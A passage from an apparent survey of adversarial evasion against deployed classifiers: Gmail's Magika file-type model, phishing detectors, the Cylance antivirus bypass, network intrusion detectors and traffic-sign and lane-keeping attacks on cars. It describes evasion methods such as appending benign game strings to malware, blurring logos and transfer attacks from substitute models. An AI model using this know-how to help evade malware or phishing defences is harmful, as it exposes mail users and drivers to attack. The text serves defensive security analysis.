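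The attacker can still train substitutes, but without the key, each one is trained on bytes scrambled differently. A change that misleads the substitutes is therefore much less likely to mislead the private model. The team simulated an attacker who trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled them all. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time.

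Training that many models itself takes substantial computing time. Fratantonio and colleagues took just under seven days to train the original Magika on one graphics card. At that rate, training 512 models on one card would take more than nine years, although an attacker could rent many cards or train each model less thoroughly.

### What the key does not stop

The deployed defence is designed to stop attackers from using the public model to work out how to fool the private one. An attacker who obtained Gmail's private parameters and key could still run a white-box attack, and one who could test enough files against Gmail itself might find a successful change without a substitute model. Nasr and colleagues don't claim to block adversarial examples built on unrelated models, and they found that changing enough bytes at random can mislead the defended model.

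A 20% success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can make several attempts. If five altered files each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 67% of the time. In practice, the chances may not be independent, since if one set of changes to a file fails, others might fail too. Repeated attempts could also alert Gmail.

Some attacks don't need a gradient. Lagadec exploited the fact that the public Magika model ignores most of a file. With one simple change to more than 1,000 malicious PowerShell and JavaScript files, he got the model to label them all as ordinary text. Scrambling the bytes that the model reads would not prevent this by itself, because the bytes that identify the script are elsewhere in the file. Lagadec tested the public model, not Gmail, so we can't conclude from his result whether Gmail's other checks would have caught the files.

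Magika's confidence score is not a reliable warning either. In July 2024, lebr0nli posted a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with the maximum score of 1.0 (*TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples*). One of Magika's developers replied that a newer version labelled the file correctly, but that complete protection was "likely an impossible task".

### What publishing the weights changed

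Publishing Magika's weights (its learned parameters) made the attack on Gmail easier, because the attacker had an exact copy of the target and could test any number of changes without sending Gmail any files. The retraining experiment gives a rough idea of how much this helped. With ten changed bytes, success fell from about 90% to 35% when the attacker had only one substitute model. But an attacker who trained enough substitutes could recover most of that difference, so keeping the weights secret would have made the attack harder without preventing it.

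Publication also let outsiders find and report weaknesses, as lebr0nli did, and gave other organisations a more accurate tool. Nasr and colleagues argue that open models also let researchers study realistic attacks and develop better defences. The Gmail defence is not strong evidence for that argument, because the researchers worked at Google and could have obtained the model anyway.

The key protects Gmail, but not the many organisations that use the public model unchanged. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025), which came out a month after the study, reports over one million downloads a month. It describes support for more than 200 file types and a faster program, but mentions neither adversarial examples nor the keyed defence. VirusTotal runs Magika on every file it receives, partly to choose which files to send to a generative AI tool that looks for malicious code. If VirusTotal and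 other users run identical weights, an attacker can use one adversarial example against all of them, although each user's other checks might still stop it.

Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, so another organisation could train its own model with its own key. That organisation would have to collect its own training files, because Google's are proprietary. The original Magika needed 24 million files, so a small company may find it easier to keep the public model and add other checks.

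### Did adding Magika make Gmail easier to attack?

The attack shows that a component can matter even when other components make the final decision. It does not show whether Magika added attack surface, because attackers were fooling file-type detectors long before Gmail used a model to detect file types.

Jana and Shmatikov tested 36 antivirus scanners and found that attackers could confuse every one of them about a file's type. They used simple, well-known viruses that the scanners could recognise and changed only the data describing each file's format. They also tried their attacks on Gmail, without knowing which scanner it used. Three attacks got through, two of them by disguising the file's type.

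The problem has persisted. According to *Masquerading*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, attackers commonly disguise a file's type when they transfer or store malware. Ange Albertini, who also worked on the Gmail study, told the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, in the 2024 talk *Fearsome File Formats* that ambiguous files "are still there" after a decade. Using a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lagadec found a real malicious PDF that a popular rule-based tool labelled as unknown data and Magika labelled as a security certificate.

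The effect of adding Magika depends on how Gmail combines Magika's label with those of the older detectors. The table shows whether the PDF scanner would examine a malicious PDF under two possible rules. Under the first, Gmail runs every scanner that any detector selects. Under the second, it follows Magika whenever the labels differ.

| Older detectors | Magika | Baseline, without Magika | Run every selected scanner | Follow Magika |
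|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Right | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | No | No |

Under the first rule, Magika can only add scanners, so it cannot worsen integrity, just as an extra filter cannot. Under the second, an attacker who fools Magika can avoid a scanner that the older detectors would have chosen. If even one such file would have been harder to get through the older system, the strict form of the claim is false.

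The Gmail test looks more like the first rule. The attacker had to remove the extension, fool the older detectors and fool Magika. In the baseline system, the first two steps would probably have been enough, so Magika may have made the attack slightly harder. The test is good evidence that Magika could fail as part of a larger attack, but it doesn't show that Magika made the attack easier.

The second rule may apply to some other file types. Nasr and colleagues write that Gmail added Magika as a complementary classifier, but ultimately relied on Magika's robustness for the types it identified more accurately. The older tools identified many of these types badly. Fratantonio's team compared tools by F1 score, which combines the share of a tool's labels that are right with the share of files of each type that it finds. On PowerShell scripts, Magika scored 99%, while `file`, a widely used rule-based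 tool, scored 1%. Gmail's older rules may have done better than `file`, but if they were similarly inaccurate, an attacker who disguises a PowerShell script from Magika mostly returns Gmail to where it was before it added Magika.

Both tools scored 100% on PDFs, so Magika had almost no room to improve the routing of ordinary PDFs. If Gmail had followed Magika's label over the older detectors' labels, it would have gained little and added a new way for routing to fail.

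Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that making Magika resist deliberate evasion would take significant work. They also reported that it had run in Gmail for more than six months without significant concerns. That record is reassuring about ordinary errors but is weak evidence of resistance to attacks, because a misrouted malicious file that no scanner flags looks like a successful delivery.

Google had good reasons to use Magika anyway. Fratantonio and colleagues reported at its release that it let Google send 11% more files to specialised scanners for malicious documents and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%. The size of the accuracy gain is less clear. The release announcement gives 50% over Google's earlier hand-written rules, whereas Nasr and colleagues quote Google as reporting a 12% gain in F1 over its rule-based systems. The Magika paper also gives 12%, but as the gain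 over the best existing tool on the paper's own test set of GitHub and VirusTotal files. The figures may differ because they use different measures or different sets of files.

More scanning can also cause false alarms. Lagadec describes a case on his own platform in which Magika labelled a harmless text message as a PowerShell script, a detector for such scripts raised a false alarm, and the platform blocked the message. Even if Gmail ran every selected scanner, adding Magika could therefore reduce availability by blocking more legitimate mail.

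Magika added attack surface in the formal sense, as almost any such component does. For scripts and other text formats, it probably replaced a weakness that anyone could exploit, often by accident, with one that takes some deliberate effort to exploit. Magika made attacks easier only if Gmail let its label override a correct one from the older detectors. The published evidence doesn't show whether Gmail did this.

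Google could settle the question by running the same attacks against the pipeline with and without Magika. It would need a large sample of malicious files, of many types, that the right scanner is known to catch. For each file, testers would measure the least effort needed to get it delivered by each version of the pipeline, counting computing time, test messages, expert work and changed bytes. If any file took less effort to deliver with Magika, the strict form would be false. To judge the weak form, Google would also need to know how often attackers send such files, and whether the extra malware they could deliver exceeds what Magika's better routing catches.

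## How do real attackers get past deployed classifiers?

Criminals get past deployed classifiers, but there is little evidence that they calculate gradients to do it. The Gmail attack took a team of researchers with a copy of the model's parameters, whereas someone who wants to steal passwords may only need to blur a logo. A designer who assumes that attackers will not bother to evade a small model may therefore be wrong, even if attackers don't use sophisticated methods against it.

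### Why attackers prefer simple methods

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Its six authors came from two universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. The idea came partly from a July 2022 research seminar where, as Apruzzese and colleagues recalled in conference slides, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

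A phisher who can get past a detector by misspelling a word has no reason to build a substitute model and calculate gradients. In a discussion that the paper quotes, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern in common, not calculating the change that fools a detector. He also asked why a company should give priority to adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

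Attackers often can't observe the model either. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account got its access legitimately, and the third looks for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth judges the content, and it is the kind of model most researchers attack. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post can bring a ban, a CAPTCHA or no immediate response. The query attack on a linear model in the earlier example needed 1,001 exact scores. An attacker would struggle to collect even a fraction of those from Facebook, because the first layer is meant to stop rapid, repeated attempts.

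Public records also contain few reports of adversarial examples. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two matches for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company may never notice a successful evasion and has little reason to publish one it does notice.

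### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The paper's best evidence comes from a security company's logs. The company's detector used several image classifiers to check whether a web page imitated a known brand. It blocked or allowed most pages automatically and sent the uncertain ones to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages involving the domains of the 40 brands that phishers targeted most, and classed 9,174 of them as uncertain.

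Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples until they had found 100. This took 4,600 pages, so only about 2% qualified. The rest had confused the detector by being unlike anything in its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks, and some used more than one. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, used cropping on 20, left out the company's name on 16 and left out the logo on 13. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image correctly, and phishers have used them for decades.

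Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be sure how anyone made these pages. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample is also biased, because it includes only pages that left the detector uncertain. A very successful gradient attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that they use only those.

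Evasion can be common even when attackers rarely use gradients. Even if all 100 phishers were guessing, the detector still failed to block their pages with confidence. The designer of a narrow component has to consider whether someone can fool it with an acceptable amount of effort, and a method that needs no mathematics takes less effort.

A page that gets past the detector still has to fool a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, using pages from a similar detector at a company they call Sigma. Sigma's detector blocks a page when it has high confidence that the page is phishing. When its confidence is only moderate, it lets the page through and queues a copy for analysts. The researchers showed these moderate-confidence pages to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing.

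Most of the pages that Sigma supplied were crude, and most participants recognised the poor imitations. But some of the better ones fooled most participants, including people with expertise in IT. A crude trick such as leaving out a logo may confuse the detector but also make the victim suspicious. Draganovic and colleagues suggest that companies should prioritise the pages that fool both detectors and people. They also describe the 9,174 pages from the earlier study as evasions, which overstates the result, since the original account says only that the detector was uncertain about them.

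### Skill instead of computing power

A contest in 2021 gives some idea of how much effort evasion takes a skilled attacker. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven machine learning detectors. Contestants had to change each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could see the probability each detector returned, but not how the detector worked inside.

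Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams achieved all 70 evasions. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries, or fewer than five per evasion. They had planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds after seeing that a rival had used only a few hundred. Instead they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team used 9,982 queries, probably by automating most of the work.

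Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, and the winners used the fewest. But they didn't finish until the last of the 42 days, while one person working alone came third with 608 queries and finished on day 12. It is hard to judge how much more work the winners did, because they deliberately waited to see what others did. Still, the contest shows that a limit of a few hundred queries would not have stopped an expert who could see the scores.

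Research papers rarely report how much money or effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. A high success rate in these papers is therefore a poor guide to whether a criminal would find the attack worthwhile.

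### Cylance and the video game

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. According to Skylight's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the model relied heavily on the text strings in a file and had a strong bias towards one video game. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

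Skylight extracted strings from the game's main program and added them to the end of malicious files. Text added there normally doesn't affect how a program runs, so Skylight didn't have to rewrite the malware. Researchers had described the same idea fifteen years earlier, when they wrote about adding "good words" to spam.

Skylight reported that the method worked on all the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) cites a reported success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. CERT, which coordinates reports of software flaws, judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case.

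Cylance released an automatic patch on 21 July, three days after Skylight published. The patch made three changes:

- The code that reads each file now looked for signs of tampering and kept them from affecting the score.
- The model now detected when a few features had too much influence on the result.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed and disputed Skylight's claim to have found a "universal" bypass. CERT expected the patch to block Skylight's strings and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the classifier by manipulating the remaining features.

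This was research and not a crime, although Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, notes that Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing. Skylight withheld the name of the game, so a criminal would have had to repeat some of the analysis. CERT's note lists no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, so anyone who looked for evasion only in CVE records could miss one of the clearest cases. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, does record it as an adversarial example.

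Skylight neither guessed nor needed a gradient. Its researchers took the product apart, which was slow, and found a change that anyone could then apply quickly. If finding a bypass costs F and applying it to one file costs v, then using it on N files costs

F/N + v per file.

The first term becomes small for a criminal group with thousands of files or a seller with many customers. The argument that attackers will not bother with difficult methods is weaker when one person's work can serve all the others. But if every file carries the same strings, which is the telltale pattern Berlin had in mind, the attacker profits only until the vendor notices and starts looking for those strings.

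Whether the model added attack surface for a Cylance customer depends on what else the customer ran. Skylight disguised files from well-known malware families, including Zeus and Dridex, by adding text at the end. This left the original bytes in place, so a customer who also ran a scanner that searches for byte patterns inside malware would still have caught any sample the scanner recognised. For a customer who had replaced that scanner with Cylance, the model would have added attack surface, because a trivial change could now get a known virus through. CERT therefore advised developers to keep using signatures and rules as well as machine learning.

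### Proofpoint and the exposed scores

Sometimes a product gives outsiders the information they need to copy its model. CVE-2019-20634 describes such a flaw in Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail filter for companies. The product wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Anyone who could send messages through the filter and read the delivered copies could collect many pairs of messages and scores.

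Researchers used such pairs to train a copy of the classifier. They could then examine the copy to learn what raised or lowered a score, and write malicious emails that would score well. This was a research demonstration, and the CVE record doesn't state how often such emails would get through.

The flaw was that the host system, Proofpoint's, disclosed the classifier's scores, which made the classifier easier to copy. Spammers on Facebook get far less information to learn from.

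### A changed file or packet still has to work

Sceptics also argue that attackers are limited in what they can change. *Computer Systems Have 99 Problems, Let's Not Make Machine Learning Another One* (Mohaisen and Chen, 2019) compares road signs with software. A stop sign has no function apart from its appearance, so an attacker can put stickers on it and it is still a stop sign. Altered malware still has to run, and an altered network attack still has to reach its target. Many published attacks ignore these requirements, which are called problem-space constraints.

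Such attacks often change the features that the model receives rather than the file. This assumes that the attacker can alter data inside the defender's system, after the features are extracted and before they reach the model, which Mohaisen and Chen consider unrealistic. An attacker without that access could choose the features they want and work backwards to a file, but the file may no longer run. They could instead change the file in ways that keep it working and see what features result, but these changes may not be enough to fool the model.

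The problem is clearest for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in the traffic between computers. Suppose a detector describes a connection by its number of packets, its total bytes and its average packet size. An attack uses 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so the average is 500. A gradient attack might fool the model by lowering the average to 400 and leaving the other two numbers unchanged. No real connection has those numbers, because 5,000 divided by 10 is 500. The attacker could add five packets of 200 bytes each, which gives 15 packets, 6,000 bytes and an average of 400, but this also changes the other two features, and the model may flag the connection because of them.

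elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that outsiders don't see the detector's output. An intruder whose connection fails may not know whether the detector flagged it. This rules out most query attacks. The methods that remain are changing traffic blindly, which they say gives inconsistent results, and building a transfer attack on a substitute trained on similar traffic.

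Detectors also change over time. Normal traffic on a network is different from one month to the next, so operators need to retrain their models. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, regular retraining could make gradient attacks less effective even when the new training data contained no adversarial examples. An attacker who spent weeks preparing a change might find that the model had moved on. (Retraining also creates an opening for poisoning.)

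*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the sceptical point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and argues that most defences against such attacks add a lot of overhead for little benefit. It also endorses the view that the most practical attacks are blind changes, which are trivially easy to make and need no knowledge of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy are more doubtful about blind changes, but they too accept that attackers can compromise these detectors. The sceptics' case is mainly against the methods in research papers, and it doesn't establish that intrusion detectors are hard to evade.

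Problem-space constraints also vary widely between kinds of input. A network intruder controls only one side of a connection, and every packet they add affects several features at once. Malware authors have more freedom, as Skylight showed by adding text that the computer ignores. They don't necessarily need gradients to use that freedom. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best.

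### When the cheapest change is enough

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues tried to measure the cost of evasion directly in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (March 2026). They trained four kinds of model on a standard collection of 11,055 websites. Thirty features describe each site, and each is set to −1 (suspicious), 0 (neutral) or +1 (legitimate).

The attacker can only make features look more legitimate, and each step has a price. Moving a surface feature, such as the site's security certificate, up by one step costs 1, which represents a change that takes no more than a day. Moving an infrastructure feature, such as the age of the domain or the amount of traffic, costs 4, because it takes weeks. The minimal evasion cost of a phishing site x is then

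MEC(x) = the lowest total cost of changing x into some x′ that the model calls legitimate.

The team calculated this exactly for phishing sites that the models had correctly detected, by searching the possible changes in order of cost. They repeated the test with smaller sets of features. They also tried a strict rule that an attacker could never make an infrastructure feature look fully legitimate.

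| Features | Rule | Accuracy on ordinary sites | Median cost to evade | Sites that could not evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Base | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | None |
| 7 surface features | Base | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | None |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Base | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | None |
| 8, mostly infrastructure | Strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 17–19% for three models, none for logistic regression |

With all 30 features, the median evasion cost was 2 for every model, regardless of its accuracy. A phisher could typically succeed by making one suspicious surface feature look legitimate. Three features accounted for between 82% and 96% of the changes. The paper names these features for one model: where the page's links lead, its security certificate and where its form sends the data.

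Allagan and colleagues explain this with a result that they admit has an elementary proof. If half of the detected sites can each get through with a single change that costs 1, the median cost is at most 1, whatever model the defender uses. The useful finding is that low-cost changes worked against all four models, so a defender would gain more from choosing different features than a different model.

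Even that may not help if one remaining feature is cheap to change. The set of eight features was mostly infrastructure, but it included the certificate, which anyone can get free, and nearly all the cheapest attacks began with it. Some sites became impossible to disguise only when the strict rule blocked the alternatives. Removing features also made the models less accurate on ordinary sites.

The numbers should be read with some caution. The collection dates from 2015 and lacks modern signals, such as whether a page looks like a known brand. Allagan and colleagues set the prices themselves, although doubling the price of surface changes doubled the median cost and left the same three features on top. The attacks changed features rather than real web pages, so Mohaisen and Chen's objection applies. It is weaker here because each change corresponds to something a phisher could do, but nobody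 checked that the altered sites would still collect passwords.

The prices may also be too high for some attackers. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier research in which the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours, so a phisher has no reason to wait months for a new domain to look established. But a phisher who breaks into an established website gets its age and traffic at once.

The effort required for evasion also explains much of the apparent disagreement between this study and the sceptics. Evasion is easy when attackers control the features that matter and can see or guess whether a change worked. A phishing detector that relies on page contents is usually closer to this case. An intrusion detector is usually closer to the harder case, where changes interfere with the attack itself and attackers get no feedback from the system.

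Designers therefore can't assume that attackers will ignore a component because it is small or obscure. People who send spam, phishing and malware already spend time getting past filters, and a new classifier in their way is one more to get past. The assumption is more plausible for a component that nobody would profit from fooling, such as one that sorts a user's own holiday photos. Even there, it supports only the weak form of the claim, and it could become false if the company later used the same model for something valuable.

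### Scanners fail without machine learning too

Evasion also has to be compared with what attackers could do to the baseline system. In a flaw made public in 2026, CVE-2026-0866 or "Zombie ZIP", a ZIP archive with a false header reportedly got past 60 of 63 antivirus products. The header specifies how programs should read the archive. A scanner that relies on a false one can misread the contents and miss the malware, much as ClamAV did when it misidentified an archive as a settings file.

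Some of those 63 products probably use machine learning, but the weakness is in the conventional code that unpacks a file before any model or signature can examine it, so going back to hand-written rules would not have removed it. The attacker still faces a problem-space constraint, because the victim's computer needs some way to open an archive whose header is wrong. Knowing that a model can be evaded is, by itself, little help to a team deciding whether to replace an older scanner with it. The team also needs to know whether appending some text, blurring a logo or buying a certificate is easier than whatever already worked against the old scanner.

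## Does fooling one component change what the whole system does?

Fooling one component often doesn't change what the whole system does. The best evidence comes from cars, where researchers have measured separately how often an attack fools the detector and how often the car then does something wrong. Several attacks that hid a stop sign from the detector in about half of all video frames never made a simulated car run the sign. Attacks designed to account for the rest of the car have been much more successful.

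### From the camera to the brakes

A self-driving system usually works in stages. A detector marks the objects in each camera frame. A tracker links the marks for each object across frames into a single record. A planner chooses how the car should respond to the object, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. The car then moves, which changes what the camera captures next.

Trackers exist because detectors make mistakes even when not under attack. A tracker typically starts a record after the detector has reported an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes it only after R consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, uses H = 4 and R = 6, and one research design uses R = 40. If an attack makes the detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing any given six frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For 40 frames it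 is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on autonomous driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against a camera detector may not be enough to affect tracking.

The attack's effect also depends on the distance at which the detector fails. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car that brakes hard needs about 15 metres to stop. If the tracker already has a record of the stop sign when the car reaches that point, hiding the sign from then on has little effect, because the planner could already have started braking. Hiding the sign while it is still too far away to detect has no effect. The attacker therefore has to keep it hidden from the time the detector could first pick it up until the car is about 15 metres away.

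### Hidden stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors change what the whole driving system does. They tested five combinations of four detectors and three attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) that use printed patterns to hide stop signs. They printed the signs at full size and filmed them beside a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, randomly dropping detections at the rate the real detector had missed the sign at each distance. The simulated car used a standard tracker, Apollo's planner and conventional controllers.

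The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average, and the best attack hid it in 71%, but none made the car cross the stop line.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the farthest five the detector couldn't find an ordinary stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one. An attack on a component can therefore have a high measured success rate partly because the component was already failing.

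The same team then redesigned the attacks around the car. Attackers usually train a pattern on images of the sign at many sizes, all equally common. But a sign of real width L at distance D appears in the image with size

s = fL/D,

where f is the camera's focal length. If the car approaches at a steady speed, the number of frames that show the sign at size s is proportional to 1/s², so the car sees a small sign far more often than a large one. The team trained the patterns on sizes in these proportions, and only on those between the braking distance and the farthest distance at which the detector could see the sign.

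The share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70% on average. The average share of frames with a hidden sign rose much less, from 55% to 74%, but within the stretch that mattered it rose from 31% to 69%.

The finding of zero violations for the older attacks also depended on how the simulated car braked. In another test at 35 mph, one of them caused no violations when the car could brake hard. With gentler braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of another driving system. An older attack on a different target, a T-shirt printed to hide its wearer from the detector, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs before any redesign and 82% afterwards. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore showed that an attack's success against a component is a poor predictor of what the car will do, but they did not show that older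 attacks were harmless.

Few researchers had tested whether fooling one component changes what the whole system does. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2021, and found that only 25.4% of the work tested whether the whole vehicle was affected. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable review of drone security, every attack was tested at the system level. Cost is one likely reason that vehicle tests are rarer, since a research vehicle can cost $250,000. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and still listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

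### Four commercial cars on a car-park roof

The best evidence from real products comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Many ordinary cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads traffic signs, which the car then displays to the driver. Some cars also react to the signs automatically.

The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 could read stop signs, C3 and C4 could read 25 mph speed limit signs, and C2 could read both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, the team tried RP₂, SIB and FTE as transfer attacks, building each attack on two substitute detectors. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

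An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needed a stop sign displayed before the car passed it, and a speed limit displayed as the car passed the sign, because the new limit applies from there.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring them between research models. The reported rates also didn't predict which attack would do best. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed on every car, while RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. Both successes hid the stop sign from C2, but neither attack hid the speed limit sign from the same car.

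### A car that remembers the sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car and showed it a sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds, and drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign in every trial, and C1 never did. A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these three cars stored the sign with its location and kept it until they had driven past.

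Wang, Xie and colleagues call this spatial memorisation and suggest it may be a major reason for the low success rate. If a car stores the signs it detects, an attacker hiding a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attacker making a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

Suppose the car has 20 independent moments at which it could detect and remember a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each moment succeeds overall with probability

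0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 10% success at each moment succeeds overall with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

At the component level, the hiding attack looks nine times as good. At the system level, it is about seven times worse.

Treating each moment as independent is a simplification. Neighbouring moments share the same light and printed pattern and nearly the same viewing angle, so attacks at those moments tend to succeed or fail together. If they were perfectly linked, hiding the sign would still succeed 90% of the time and inventing one only 10%. Real cases probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *AdROD* (2026) hints that the links are strong. It simulated a car approaching a stop sign that carried one of the redesigned patterns from the 2023 study. With an undefended detector, the share of missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed, not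 on how many frames per second the detector processed. If every frame were a separate chance to spot the sign, more frames should have helped.

The team's own metrics follow the same logic, but let the success rate vary with distance. Divide the detection distance d into n equal segments, and let hᵢ be the share of frames in segment i in which a hiding attack works. Let v be the car's speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car then has d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign in total, and d/(nvt) in each segment. The estimated success of a hiding attack is

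SysHA = the product of hᵢ^(d/(nvt)) over all n segments.

If aᵢ is the corresponding success rate for making a false sign appear, then

SysAA = 1 − the product of (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) over all n segments.

One segment with a low success rate is enough to make a hiding attack fail. If the attack works in every frame over half the distance and in no frame over the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but SysHA is zero. With the same rates, SysAA is 100%.

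The team recalculated the three hiding attacks this way, using filmed signs and giving the attacker full access to the detector:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory (SysHA) |
|---|---|---|
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

When they transferred the attacks to six other research detectors, the average success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% with memory. SIB proposed both a hiding and an appearing attack. With full access, the hiding attack was about three times as successful per frame, but with memory the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6% against 45.1%. A technique for making false signs work over a wider range of distances improved success per frame by about 22%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

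But memory can't fully explain what happened on the roof. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, and C2, the only car the attacks fooled, did have one. Some attacks may have failed because the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' detectors, in which case they would have failed with or without memory.

For safety, the researchers also drove at only 5 mph, which gave the cars plenty of time to detect a sign. At that speed, a car takes about 20 seconds to cover 45 metres, so if it needs one second to memorise a sign, it has roughly the 20 chances in the example above. At 25 mph it has about four. With four independent chances, an attack that works 90% of the time on each would hide the sign 66% of the time. The same patterns might therefore have hidden signs more often at street speeds.

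The team tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the prediction that false signs are easier comes from the formulas and from research detectors. The team also estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands, and different models from one brand may use different systems.

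False signs are a bigger problem than hidden ones for the claim that a component adds no attack surface. Hiding a sign mostly leaves drivers where they would be in a car that doesn't read signs, unless they have come to rely on the display. But if the car brakes for a false sign, the attacker has caused a harm that they couldn't have caused this way without the component. The car's memory of signs makes this attack easier.

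### How steering can make a small error grow

Automated lane centring finds the lane lines with a camera and steers to keep the car between them. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) attacked a version from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, using a road patch printed with grey marks that looked like dirt. The patch would make the detector register a bend in the lane, although a person would still see the real lane lines.

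One fooled frame barely moves the car, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn, to 0.25° every hundredth of a second on the models examined. Even if a frame led the software to command a 90° turn, the steering could move only 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 45 mph, this would shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The car has to drift 73.5 centimetres to leave its lane on a highway.

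A controller normally corrects small errors too. Suppose it removes a tenth of the car's distance from the lane centre between one frame and the next, while the detector's mistake in frame k adds dₖ. If eₖ is the distance at frame k, then

eₖ₊₁ = 0.9eₖ + dₖ.

If a single mistake moves the car 1 centimetre, later corrections reduce the distance to about 1 millimetre after 20 frames. If an attacker causes the same mistake in every frame, the corrections can't remove the error, and the distance builds up towards 10 centimetres.

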